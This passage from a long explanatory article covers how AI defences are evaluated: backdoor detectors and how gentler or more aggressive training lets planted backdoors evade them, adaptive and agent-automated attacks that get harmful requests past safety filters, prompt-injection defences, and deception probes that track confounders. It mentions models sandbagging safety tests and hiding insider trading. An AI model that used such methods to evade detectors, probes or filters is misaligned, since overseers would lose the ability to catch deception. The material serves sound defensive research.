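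The impossibility result may not apply in practice either, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a cryptographically scrambled program. But trained networks are hard to read, so a less exact version of the problem could still occur. Developers can also observe the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot do. In the cryptographic construction, anyone with the secret key could easily find the trigger, and records of training might be similarly useful.

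The theorems therefore leave open whether detectors of deceptive models can work, but they show that a detector needs something to exploit, such as a restriction on the attacker, a simple class of functions or knowledge of how the model was made.

### Can someone defeat every set of guardrails?

A more sweeping claim comes from Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, which appeared in a journal in 2026. It concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that are meant to stop a chatbot from answering forbidden requests. In a statement about the paper, NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, announced a proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. The proof adapts Gödel's theorem that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable. It has four steps:

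1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a prompt, and output it. This program would be short, since it contains little besides the number n, and even a million takes only 20 bits to write down. It would output a prompt that no program so short can output, which is a contradiction.
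4. The checker therefore cannot verify the statement for any prompt, although it is true of many.

Vassilev's conclusion that some forbidden prompts will get past any guardrails does not follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that can write a prompt, and a filter does not need to know that length to block the prompt. For example, if a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb", the proof applies to this infinite set of prompts, yet a simple word search blocks them all. The search in the third step even relies on a program going through the forbidden prompts, which requires some way to recognise them. Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has the same gap between the unprovable statement and the conclusion.

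The sound theorems in this area prove less. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can output any text. They show that a perfect filter, which blocks every forbidden output and no permitted one, exists exactly when the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some program gives the right verdict on every text in a finite time. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on computer programs that would ever delete a file is not, because no algorithm can work out in every case what a program will eventually do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) has a similar result for programs that an AI agent tries to run, and adds that a finite blacklist always misses some dangerous ones.

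For an undecidable policy, every filter makes infinitely many errors, but they may be extremely rare in use. Amer and colleagues point out that, for any fixed mix of outputs, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and hardly ever blocks anything permitted, though no general procedure will find it. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle. A system that can intercept every attempt to delete a file can stop all of them without predicting anything.

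Vassilev recommends that operators keep looking for new attacks, update their guardrails and limit the damage when one fails. This is good advice, but the long record of broken defences supports it much more strongly than Gödel's theorem does.

### Four sources of an unexplained success

None of these theorems guarantees that a detector will work on a large network, and none rules out that a particular detector will catch the attacks it meets. If a detector works, it is because of facts about the attack, the data or the model that could have been different. There are at least four possibilities:

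- The attack leaves a trace. Whoever made the attack also changed something they had no need to change, and the detector responds to it. The upsampling patterns in generated pictures are a trace of this sort, although the people who use generators are mostly not trying to hide anything. The detector will work until people adopt a method that leaves a different trace or none.
- The test data carry a confounder, such as the file formats in the GenImage collection. A detector that relies on it can fail as soon as somebody collects the data differently, even if attackers change nothing.
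- The attack used in the test was weak. Defensive distillation, with its gradient masking, owed its early scores to this.
- The model has a real regularity that nobody understands yet. The lie detector with unrelated questions may be an example, since the weights learned on one model also worked on several others. A regularity like this may last for years, but nobody can say in advance where it ends.

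A high score alone could come from any of these sources, or from several at once. The detector that relied on the blank borders of handwritten digits scored well because of a trace, a confounder and a weak attack. The source can remain unclear even after careful work, as it did for the defection probe.

An operator's concerns should depend on what the detector picks up. If it relies on a trace left by the attack, the operator needs to know how easily an attacker could avoid leaving it. If it relies on a confounder, collecting new data may be enough to expose the problem.

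### The traces that planted backdoors leave

Many backdoor detectors look for traces that planting a backdoor leaves behind. The usual way to plant one in an image classifier is to stamp a pattern on some of the training pictures and give them the attacker's chosen label. Spectral methods look for a direction along which the activations for these doctored pictures differ from the rest. Goldwasser and colleagues infer from the success of such methods that backdoors planted through doctored data are probably detectable. They also built backdoors that need no doctored data, for simple networks, and proved that spectral methods cannot find these backdoors without also solving the hard mathematical problems the proof relies on.

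Another kind of trace is a shortcut between labels. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, give the example of a face recognition system that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a certain symbol appears in the picture. In an honest system, one would have to change a large part of most faces to get this answer. In the backdoored one, adding the symbol is enough. Their detector uses the difference in three steps:

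1. For one label, it searches for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the system give that label to all pictures.
2. It repeats the search for every other label.
3. It checks whether one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest. If so, that label is probably the attacker's target, and the patch is an approximate copy of the trigger.

Here the designers knew from the start what the detector should respond to, so they could say when it might fail. It works only if the trigger is small and effective on nearly any picture, and if most labels are free of backdoors. An attacker might evade it with a trigger that works only on pictures from some classes, and the designers proposed an extension for that case.

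The detector's search must also find the shortcut. In one of the simple networks that Goldwasser and colleagues built, adding the same small change to any input reverses the answer. So a shortcut exists, but no efficient search can find it if their cryptographic assumption is right.

### How the test backdoors were made

Detectors for text classifiers have depended on something less obvious. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three detectors. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, search for a possible trigger. The other, called Meta Classifier, learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics about their weights. On 140 models from a public competition, the detectors did reasonably well:

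| Detector | Clean models passed | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta Classifier | 100% | 69% |

The researchers then planted backdoors of their own and varied how intensively the models trained on the doctored examples. In the gentle version, they doctored 0.5% of the examples instead of 3%, used a lower learning rate and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked. In the aggressive version, they raised the learning rate and trained for much longer. Each version made the backdoors harder to detect than ordinary training did in 12 of 18 comparisons. On one collection of texts, Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

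In the cases Yan and colleagues examined closely, gentle training lowered the models' confidence in the attacker's label, so a search that reached the true trigger might not identify it. Aggressive training removed most of the slope around the trigger, which the search needs to find it. It also moved the weights far from those of the backdoored models used to train Meta Classifier.

The detectors had therefore relied partly on traces left by one particular way of planting backdoors. Researchers usually choose training settings that produce a reliable backdoor quickly. An attacker needs to train the model only once and may care more about avoiding detection, so there is little reason to expect them to choose the same settings.

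The competition's organisers had tried to provide variety. Their full collection for language tasks contained 420 models and 197 trigger phrases, but the learning rates varied only by a factor of four. Testing a detector on many triggers could not show how much it depended on the training settings.

Yan and colleagues tested only RoBERTa-base, a model far smaller than current chatbots, on only two text datasets, so their figures may not apply to larger models or newer detectors. They suggest including backdoors from gentler and more aggressive training when designing detectors, which should help against attackers who use similar settings.

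## How is a defence tested against an opponent who knows it?

An attacker who knew that the backdoor detectors depended on ordinary training settings would choose different settings. Designers therefore need to look for such weaknesses themselves.

Carlini and colleagues explained in 2019 how to test a defence against adversarial examples when the attacker knows how the defence works. Their rules are simple but hard to follow well, as the thirteen defences broken in 2020 show.

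### What the attacker may know

Testers start from a threat model, in which they should assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, because a method is hard to keep secret and hard to replace once it leaks. Cryptographers call this rule Kerckhoffs' principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who stated it in 1883.

Designers may still keep a small secret, like the key to a code, if they can easily replace it and attackers cannot work it out by using the system. Fresh random noise for every picture meets both conditions. A secret list of numbers that is added unchanged to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows what an output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to recover the list.

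Some designers have instead assumed an attacker who does not know the defence exists. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for this. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their study of ten detectors, but only to show that many failed even against this attacker. They later regretted not making this clear, and discouraged others from citing the study to support such tests.

Once the defence is finished, its designers have to try as hard as they can to break it. They should ask why existing attacks fail and how someone could change them to make them work. Running a well-known attack with its usual settings isn't enough, because the attack's inventors adapted it to other defences. Running several nearly identical attacks adds little. Testing with an attack that the designers also used to train the model is likely to make the defence look stronger than it is.

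Outsiders can check the result much more easily if the designers release their code and the trained model. For their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. In 2019, only about one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

The opponent may also be a training process, since training a model against a detector can make the model honest or make it evade the detector.

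### Results that a working attack cannot produce

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is not working properly. Carlini and colleagues describe several checks that can reveal a faulty attack. Most of them rest on one fact. If a set of alterations S′ contains everything in a smaller set S, then

max over x′ in S′ of L(f(x′), y) ≥ max over x′ in S of L(f(x′), y),

because an attacker who may choose from S′ can ignore the additional options. For the same reason, the best possible attack never gets worse when the attacker has more time or more information. If the measured success rate falls, the attack was not the best one available.

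The simplest way to check an attack is to remove the limit on how much it can change the input. An attacker who can alter a picture of a cat in any way can replace it with a picture of a dog, so the attack should always succeed. A large limit can have nearly the same effect. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the attacker can move every value by 0.5, they can turn any picture into the same plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. If accuracy stays above chance, the attack is faulty. It may have no useful slope to follow, or its code may contain a mistake.

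Attacks that take many small steps should also do better than those that take a single large one. If they do worse, the steps may be too large, or the slope may be a poor guide to the attack's next step. Designers can check that an attack takes enough steps by doubling the number. If the success rate rises, the attack had not finished and the reported accuracy was too high. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, and they mention a case that required a million.

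Finally, an attacker who has the model's weights can do everything that one who sees only its answers can do, so should succeed at least as often. If an attack that uses only the answers succeeds more often than one that follows the gradient, the defence is probably masking its gradient. The simplest answer-only attack tries thousands of random changes to each picture. If it finds errors that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack needs fixing.

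Attacks that don't use gradients can fail even against a weak defence, especially one that makes random changes. The tester can fix the randomness at one value and try again. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness is blocking it. The tester can also remove every component meant to provide security and attack the remaining model. If that model still looks robust, the attack is failing for a reason unrelated to the defence.

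Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence might pass all their checks and that a strong one might not. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences they knew, failed some of them. Tramèr and colleagues found that some designers had used attacks that maximised a quantity that did not properly track success. Even a perfect search for its maximum could end at a picture that the model still classified correctly, so running the attack for more steps would not reveal the flaw.

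### Counting the best attack on each picture

Even with good attacks, designers can add up the results in a way that flatters the defence. Suppose they try three attacks on four pictures:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | wrong | right | right | right | 75% |
| Attack B | right | wrong | right | right | 75% |
| Attack C | right | right | wrong | right | 75% |
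| Best attack on each picture | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 25% |

The model classifies 75% of the pictures correctly under each attack, so a paper could truthfully report that no attack lowered accuracy below 75%. But an attacker who has a copy of the model can try all three attacks on each picture and use whichever works, which lowers accuracy to 25%.

In symbols, let c be 1 if the model classifies the altered picture a(x) correctly and 0 if it does not. The number that matters is

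average over x of [ min over a of c(a(x)) ],

where a ranges over the attacks. It can never be higher than the lowest of the separate averages, and in the example it is 50 percentage points lower. Carlini and colleagues say that the two are often very close in practice, but the only way to find out is to count picture by picture. This also settles comparisons in which one defence does better against attack A and another against attack B, provided that both have the same threat model.

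The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email on a user's behalf. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that restricts an agent's actions from outside the model. A standard attack succeeded in 4.2% of cases on average, and an attack adapted to Progent succeeded in 2.6%.

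An attacker who knows about Progent can still use the standard attack, so their success rate in these tests is at least 4.2%, and it would be 6.8% if the two attacks succeeded on entirely different tasks. The adapted attack's lower success rate mostly shows that it was no stronger than the standard attack, not that Progent withstands informed attackers better than uninformed ones. The gap may also be partly chance, since there were only three runs. The researchers claimed only that Progent held against this attack, and they called the contrast with defences that adaptive attacks had broken suggestive, not conclusive.

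### Planting an error for the attack to find

The checks so far can only reveal a faulty attack if it happens to produce an odd result. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022), the researchers test the attack directly by giving it a network that certainly has an error. For each picture, the test has four steps:

1. Make many randomly altered copies of the picture. Some have alterations clearly smaller than the threat model allows, and others have alterations of exactly the maximum size.
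2. Run the copies through the defended network up to its last layer and record the activations.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the original picture and the slightly altered copies, and another label to the copies at the limit. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the picture.
4. Run the designers' attack on this new network and see whether it finds an allowed alteration that changes the label.

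Every copy at the limit is such an alteration, so there are alterations for the attack to find. The rest of the network is unchanged, including most of what might hinder an attack. If the attack fails on this modified network, its failure on the original is no evidence of robustness.

The attack's score is the share of pictures on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues required at least 95%. They applied the test to thirteen published evaluations, and eleven failed. Stronger attacks had already broken most of the defences in these evaluations, and the researchers broke the rest, so the test would have caught most of a group of evaluations that were too weak. Because the group was not a sample of all evaluations, the result does not show how many evaluations in general are flawed.

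Two of the defences had not been broken before. One was a classifier by Sarkar and colleagues, whose reported accuracy under attack was 60.15%. The original attack found the planted error only 4% of the time. The code let some of the network's internal settings change during the attack, so the network being attacked kept changing. When Zimmermann and colleagues froze these settings and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted error, and the accuracy of the real classifier fell to 1% or less.

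The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues. For detectors, the test has two versions. In the first, the planted example must change the label without triggering the detector. But a detector built for the original network may rarely react to the new one, so an attack that doesn't account for the detector could still pass. The second version therefore requires the attack to find an example that the detector *does* flag. Yang and colleagues' attack didn't account for the detector, and scored 26% and 63%. An attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from a claimed 99% to below 12%.

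Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to change whatever label the network gave, even when that label was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not reveal this because the new network always labels the original picture correctly. In the other, the planted errors were so easy to find that random search found them more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and comparing the attack with random search.

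An attack can also fail the test even though it is good enough to break the real defence. Four of the thirteen stronger attacks failed the test despite drastically lowering the defence's accuracy. Their scores suggest that even better attacks exist.

The test mainly changes who has to prove what. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to a mistake in one line, without showing that the theorem is false. Critics of a defence have usually had to produce adversarial examples, which can take months. With a planted error, a reviewer can show much faster that the evidence is worthless, even if the defence later turns out to be sound.

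### When a detector's claim implies too much

Researchers can also check a detection defence without attacking it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier, though an extremely slow one. A claim about a detector therefore implies a claim about a classifier, which researchers can compare with the much better records of what classifiers can do.

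Tramèr considers a classifier with a detector attached, which either labels a picture or rejects it. This system is robust for a picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. One can turn such a system into a classifier that never rejects anything:

1. Run the system on the picture. If it gives a label, return that label.
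2. If it rejects the picture, search all pictures within ε/2 for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that one.

This classifier is correct for every alteration of x up to size ε/2. Suppose an attacker alters x by at most that much. If the system accepts the altered picture, the label is right, because the system never gives a wrong label within ε of x. If the system rejects it, the search must find something, since x itself is within ε/2 and the system accepts x. The search may find a different picture, but that picture is within ε/2 of the altered one and so within ε of x, which means its label is also right.

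The same principle applies to codes that protect messages against noise. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect one or two flipped bits because the three copies no longer match. But the receiver can reliably restore the original only if noise flips at most one of them, since 110 could be 111 with one flip or 000 with two.

Step 2 would take far too long with a real network because it searches an enormous number of pictures, but Tramèr uses the slow classifier to judge whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. Miller and colleagues, for example, claimed that their detector had 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against alterations up to size 2.9. If this were true, the slow classifier would have 75% accuracy up to size 1.45. The best classifier then known had about 30%. Either Miller and colleagues had made a major advance in classification without reporting it,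 or their test had missed successful attacks.

Tramèr examined 14 published detectors in this way, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. He calculated the accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. One detector for CIFAR-10 had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which gives an accuracy of 56% at distance 4. The best classifier known had an accuracy of 10% at distance 2. The calculation may understate the accuracy, because it can count the same picture as an error more than once. It can't be done for detectors whose designers report only an AUROC, so Tramèr left those out.

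One claim was absurd even without the theorem, because it covered alterations of handwritten digits up to size 8.9. That is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker can replace a 3 with an 8.

Tramèr thinks it unlikely that a classifier with unlimited time would be that much better, but admits that nobody knows. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and the evidence suggests that data, not computing power, limits robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy under attack on the training pictures, though not on new ones.

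Certified defences provide some support for the theorem, because a weak attack cannot inflate a proven accuracy. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified classifier had 39% accuracy against changes of 4 steps out of 255 per colour value, and a certified detector had 37% against changes of 8 steps. This is almost exactly what one would expect from the theorem if the doubled distance is detection's only real advantage.

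A detector can pass this check and still be useless. One of the two detectors whose claims looked plausible had 66% accuracy at 8 steps, compared with 79% for the best classifier at 4, but Tramèr and colleagues had already broken that detector in 2020. The proof also does not cover stickers, because it depends on adding distances, and the usual way of measuring a sticker's size does not allow this.

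### How much of the testing can a program do?

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is scarce. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such attacks "cannot be automated", and no single strategy would have defeated all of the thirteen defences they studied. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, guessed why it might fail, chose a quantity for the attack to maximise, and revised that quantity when the attack did badly.

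In the same year, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks that need no tuning by hand. The RobustBench leaderboard bases its scores on it. A standard collection makes scores comparable and helps designers avoid some common mistakes, but it cannot adapt to a new design. Two of the four stronger attacks that failed Zimmermann and colleagues' test came from this collection. Against one of the two defences, an attack from AutoAttack reduced accuracy from 32% to 8%, which was enough to discredit the claim. Another published attack reduced it to less than 1%.

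AI agents might be able to adapt to a defence in a way that a fixed collection of attacks cannot, because they can read the defence's code and write an attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test this ability. They searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 on distinct defences with public code. They could get the code for only 46 of these papers to run within a few hours each, which gave them 51 defences. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. The agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it can alter each picture, and succeeds if it reduces accuracy to below half its normal level.

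Agents do far better on the exercises than on the researchers' own code. According to Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, these were the success rates:

| Agent | Exercises | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Much of the difficulty of attacking these defences has little to do with how robust they are. In the first version of the study, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences into a usable form, obtained a gradient for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and completed an attack on 11. No agent succeeded against any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library. A defence may therefore survive such an agent because its code is messy. Successful attacks aren't conclusive either,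 since the researchers may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings for them.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers asked newer agents to invent better attack algorithms. The agents worked in a loop without human help, using a library of more than 30 published methods and a program that scored each new attempt. The best algorithm by Claude Opus 4.6 got 80% of 40 harmful requests past OpenAI's filter GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, compared with 48% for the best published method. In a test of prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it, another of the agent's algorithms succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. The agent had developed that algorithm on other models and for a different task.

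The agents made most of their progress by recombining and tuning published ideas, and they did much worse without the library. Tramèr and colleagues also broke thirteen defences by recombining known ideas, so this is less of a limitation than it may seem. *Claudini* argues that this kind of automated research should be the minimum test for any defence.

The claim from 2020 is therefore too strong. It was right about fixed collections of attacks, but agents have since carried out the whole task, from reading the code to a successful attack, for about a third of the real defences in *AutoAdvExBench*. The agents in *Claudini* did a narrower job, looking for better ways to maximise a quantity that people had already chosen. Tramèr and colleagues considered choosing this quantity the key to an adaptive attack, and *Claudini* did not test whether agents can choose it for an unfamiliar defence.

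Nasr and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that designers have mostly tested language-model defences with fixed lists of attack texts or weak search methods. *AutoDojo* (2026) offers an automatic attacker that adapts its prompt injections to the defence. Tests of ten defences on five models showed that fixed lists often make a defence look better than it is.

An automatic attacker's failure is harder to interpret. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, tried *AutoDojo* with one model and found that it hardly improved on the original attacks. The paper left *AutoDojo* out of its reported tests because it put so little pressure on the defence, and said that stronger attacks would be needed in that setting. Attacks written by people can have the same problem. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested handwritten adaptive attacks on three recent models, and success rates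 rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%, from 5.0% to 5.6% and from 0.9% to 3.0%. The paper took this as a sign that attacks lag behind defences, not as proof that the models are safe.

A planted error could also help designers distinguish a strong defence from a weak attacker. They could weaken the defence so that it certainly lets some injections through, then check whether the same attacker finds them. If it does not, its failure against the full defence should be treated as very little evidence that the defence is strong.

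## How can one find out what a detector responds to?

A detector can fail without an attacker because it has learned the wrong thing. This happened with the image detectors that picked up signs of JPEG compression and the malware detector that partly told app stores apart. To find such mistakes, researchers need to know which feature of the data the detector relies on. Detectors of lies and deception in language models are the best case to study, because in 2026 several teams tested what they rely on.

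### Setting a confounder against the target

The most direct test has three steps:

1. Name a confounder, something that goes along with the target in the training data and that the detector might have learned instead.
2. Build new test data in which the confounder and the target run against each other.
3. See which of them the detector follows.

Suppose the lies in a lie detector's training data are mostly long and the true answers mostly short. Researchers can then test the detector on short lies and long true answers. If it flags the true answers as lies, it has mainly learned to measure length.

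The formula for two bell curves shows how to read the result. Suppose a lie raises the detector's score by A standard deviations and length raises it by B. The AUROC is then

- Φ((A + B)/√2) if the lies are long and the true answers short,
- Φ(A/√2) if all answers are equally long,
- Φ((A − B)/√2) if the lies are short and the true answers long.

With A = 1 and B = 2, these come to 0.98, 0.76 and 0.24. Someone who saw only the 0.98 could not tell that length contributed twice as much as lying. The 0.24 means that the confounder counts for more than the target when the two conflict, not that the detector fails to respond to lies.

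### Simpler controls

Some controls do not require a named confounder. In a *random-label control*, researchers shuffle the labels "lie" and "truth" and train the detector again. A linear probe can fit almost any labels if it has fewer training examples than activations per example. One experiment in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) used 1,200 training texts with 5,376 activations each, so a perfect score on the training texts would not be evidence that the probe detects lies. On new texts, a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance. If it does better, the test is faulty, perhaps because some texts are in both the training and the test data. The control cannot reveal a confounder, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between the labels and the confounder.

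Researchers can also run the procedure on a network with random weights. If the probe still works, its signal comes from the text, since the network has learned nothing. MacDiarmid and colleagues did something similar when they tried their two-text probe on Claude 2 without the backdoor. A simpler version leaves out the network and trains a classifier on word counts. When Kumar did this for the smallest model, the AUROC was about 0.56, compared with 0.999 for the probe, so the choice of words cannot explain the probe's success.

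Finally, one can remove a suspected cue and measure how much the score falls. Kumar suspected that deception probes might detect how uncertain a model's next-word prediction is. Statistically removing this uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004 in 12 comparisons, so it is unlikely to explain the probes' performance.

None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe reads. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) cite Hewitt and Liang's warning that a probe may achieve high accuracy by learning the task itself, even if the model does not represent the property.

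### What intervening on the activations adds

To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers can change the activations while the model is running. If h is the list of activations and u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (u·h)u

is the same list with everything along that direction removed. The researchers let the model continue from h′ and see whether it still lies. They can also add a multiple of u and see whether it lies more or less. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, cite an experiment by Li and colleagues, who shifted activations along directions associated with truth and made a model's answers substantially more truthful.

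If the behaviour does not change, the model may not use that direction, or it may have the same information elsewhere. Moustafa and colleagues describe a test for the second possibility, in which one trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats these steps. If the probes fail only after many rounds, the information is spread over many directions.

Researchers who use an intervention still need to test for confounders. Suppose a model has been told to lie, and a direction represents obedience to instructions. Removing that direction might make the model tell the truth, and the researchers could easily mistake it for a direction that represents lying. Yoo and Skapars admit that they did no interventions to check their interpretations, so their claims about what the directions encode are only descriptive.

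### A successful deception probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the probe that most later studies took as their starting point. They used Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published, and a list of simple facts. The main version of the probe works as follows:

1. Tell the model to pretend to be an honest person, and insert a fact as its answer, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal".
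2. Insert the same fact after telling the model to pretend to be a deceptive person.
3. Record the activations at each token of the answer except the last five, so that the sentence breaks off before it becomes true or false.
4. Train a linear probe to tell which of the two instructions the model received.

A second version used short role-playing scenes in which a character has a reason to lie or to be honest. The researchers tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as a model that hides its insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test (*sandbagging*). The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

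Cooney and colleagues later rebuilt the probe and found that the published code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled across all the chat answers, when it should have used each answer's average score. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught in the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2% but left the AUROC unchanged.

A more basic difficulty with the design is that the two training texts contain the same words after the instruction, so the label "deceptive" means only that someone told the model to be deceptive. The probe may have learned to detect an intention to deceive, as its designers hoped, or only an instruction to deceive.

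### Fifteen characters with false beliefs

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this probe and seven other methods on models playing a role. They wrote 15 *system prompts*, the instructions a chat model receives before a conversation begins. Each told the model to be someone whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five of the characters could exist today, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Another five were fictional, including a wizard from the Harry Potter books, and five were historical, including a medieval physician.

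The team used about 100 yes-or-no questions per character, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. For each question, they collected one answer from the character and one from the model's ordinary assistant. They kept a question only if the assistant consistently gave the correct answer and the character clearly contradicted it. The final collection has 8,916 answers from three models, and a researcher checked every one.

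The team counted the character's answers as lies because they contradict what the model says as an assistant when it has no reason to lie. The team's reason for this choice is practical. A false answer may mislead the user who reads it, whatever produced it, even if one could object that an actor who plays a flat-earther is not lying.

Most probes did well in this first test. But every false answer came with a character's system prompt and every true one with the assistant's, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. The team therefore put both answers after the character's prompt, so that only the answers differed. The AUROC of the main probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

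Moving an answer to a different prompt might itself have lowered the probes' scores. To check this, the team also inserted both answers after the assistant's prompt. The same probe then scored 0.819, and the average over all probes was slightly higher than in the first test. The shared prompt lowers the probes' scores mainly when it belongs to a character who would not give the true answer.

### Likelihood, belief and compliance

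The team suspected three confounders and built a reversed test for each:

- *Likelihood.* Models usually find true answers more likely than false ones. In this test, the model first sees a series of questions in which false answers earn points, so it expects the next answer to be false as well.
- *Persona belief.* The system prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and that her answer may or may not agree with this belief. A probe that follows Nora's belief will treat 42 as the lie.
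- *Compliance.* The prompt demands a number in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which obeys it.

These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0 in the last three columns means the probe tracked the confounder, or something correlated with it, almost every time.

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
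|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or deceptive (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-playing scenes (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" with yes and no (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful, an older method | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
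| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| "Did you lie?" after each answer (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The two-text probe | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |

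Only one earlier probe stayed above chance when truth ran against compliance, but it had ranked answers mostly the wrong way round in the first test. Its designers had chosen its direction by trial. Reversing it raises its score in the first test from 0.196 to 0.804, but its score when truth runs against compliance then drops to 0.044, so it fails that test as the other probes do.

The performance of the probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompt hardly changed when the test answers shared a prompt. Its training data had already made the prompt useless as a clue. But the true answers in that data repeated information from the system prompt, and the false ones contradicted it. This may be why the probe failed so badly when the false answer fitted the prompt and the true one didn't.

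The results for compliance depend on the model. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, five of the nine probes were above chance in that test and two were nearly perfect. The claim that deception probes detect disobedience is therefore too strong in general, though it fits the Llama results well.

### What the two-text probe's low score means

The two-text probe scored 0.549 on the characters, barely better than guessing. This does not refute MacDiarmid and colleagues, who claimed only that their probe could predict when a model with a planted backdoor would misbehave. Llama has no such backdoor, so their claim gives no reason to expect the probe to detect a flat-earther.

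The low score is evidence against the broader claim that the direction represents dishonesty in general. It also leaves open whether the probe detected the coming harm in the sleeper agents or only a coding question with the year 2024. One could test this by training another model to write sound code in both years, but in a different style for each. If the two-text direction also separated the years in that model, it would be detecting the switch in behaviour rather than the harm.

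### A repaired probe

von Klinski and colleagues then tried to remove the confounders from the training data. They started with true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, some of them negated. To these they added questions with an instruction always to give the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt says to answer "No" whatever the question, and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. The honest answer disobeys the instruction and is also very unlikely, so neither compliance nor likelihood can serve as a shortcut.

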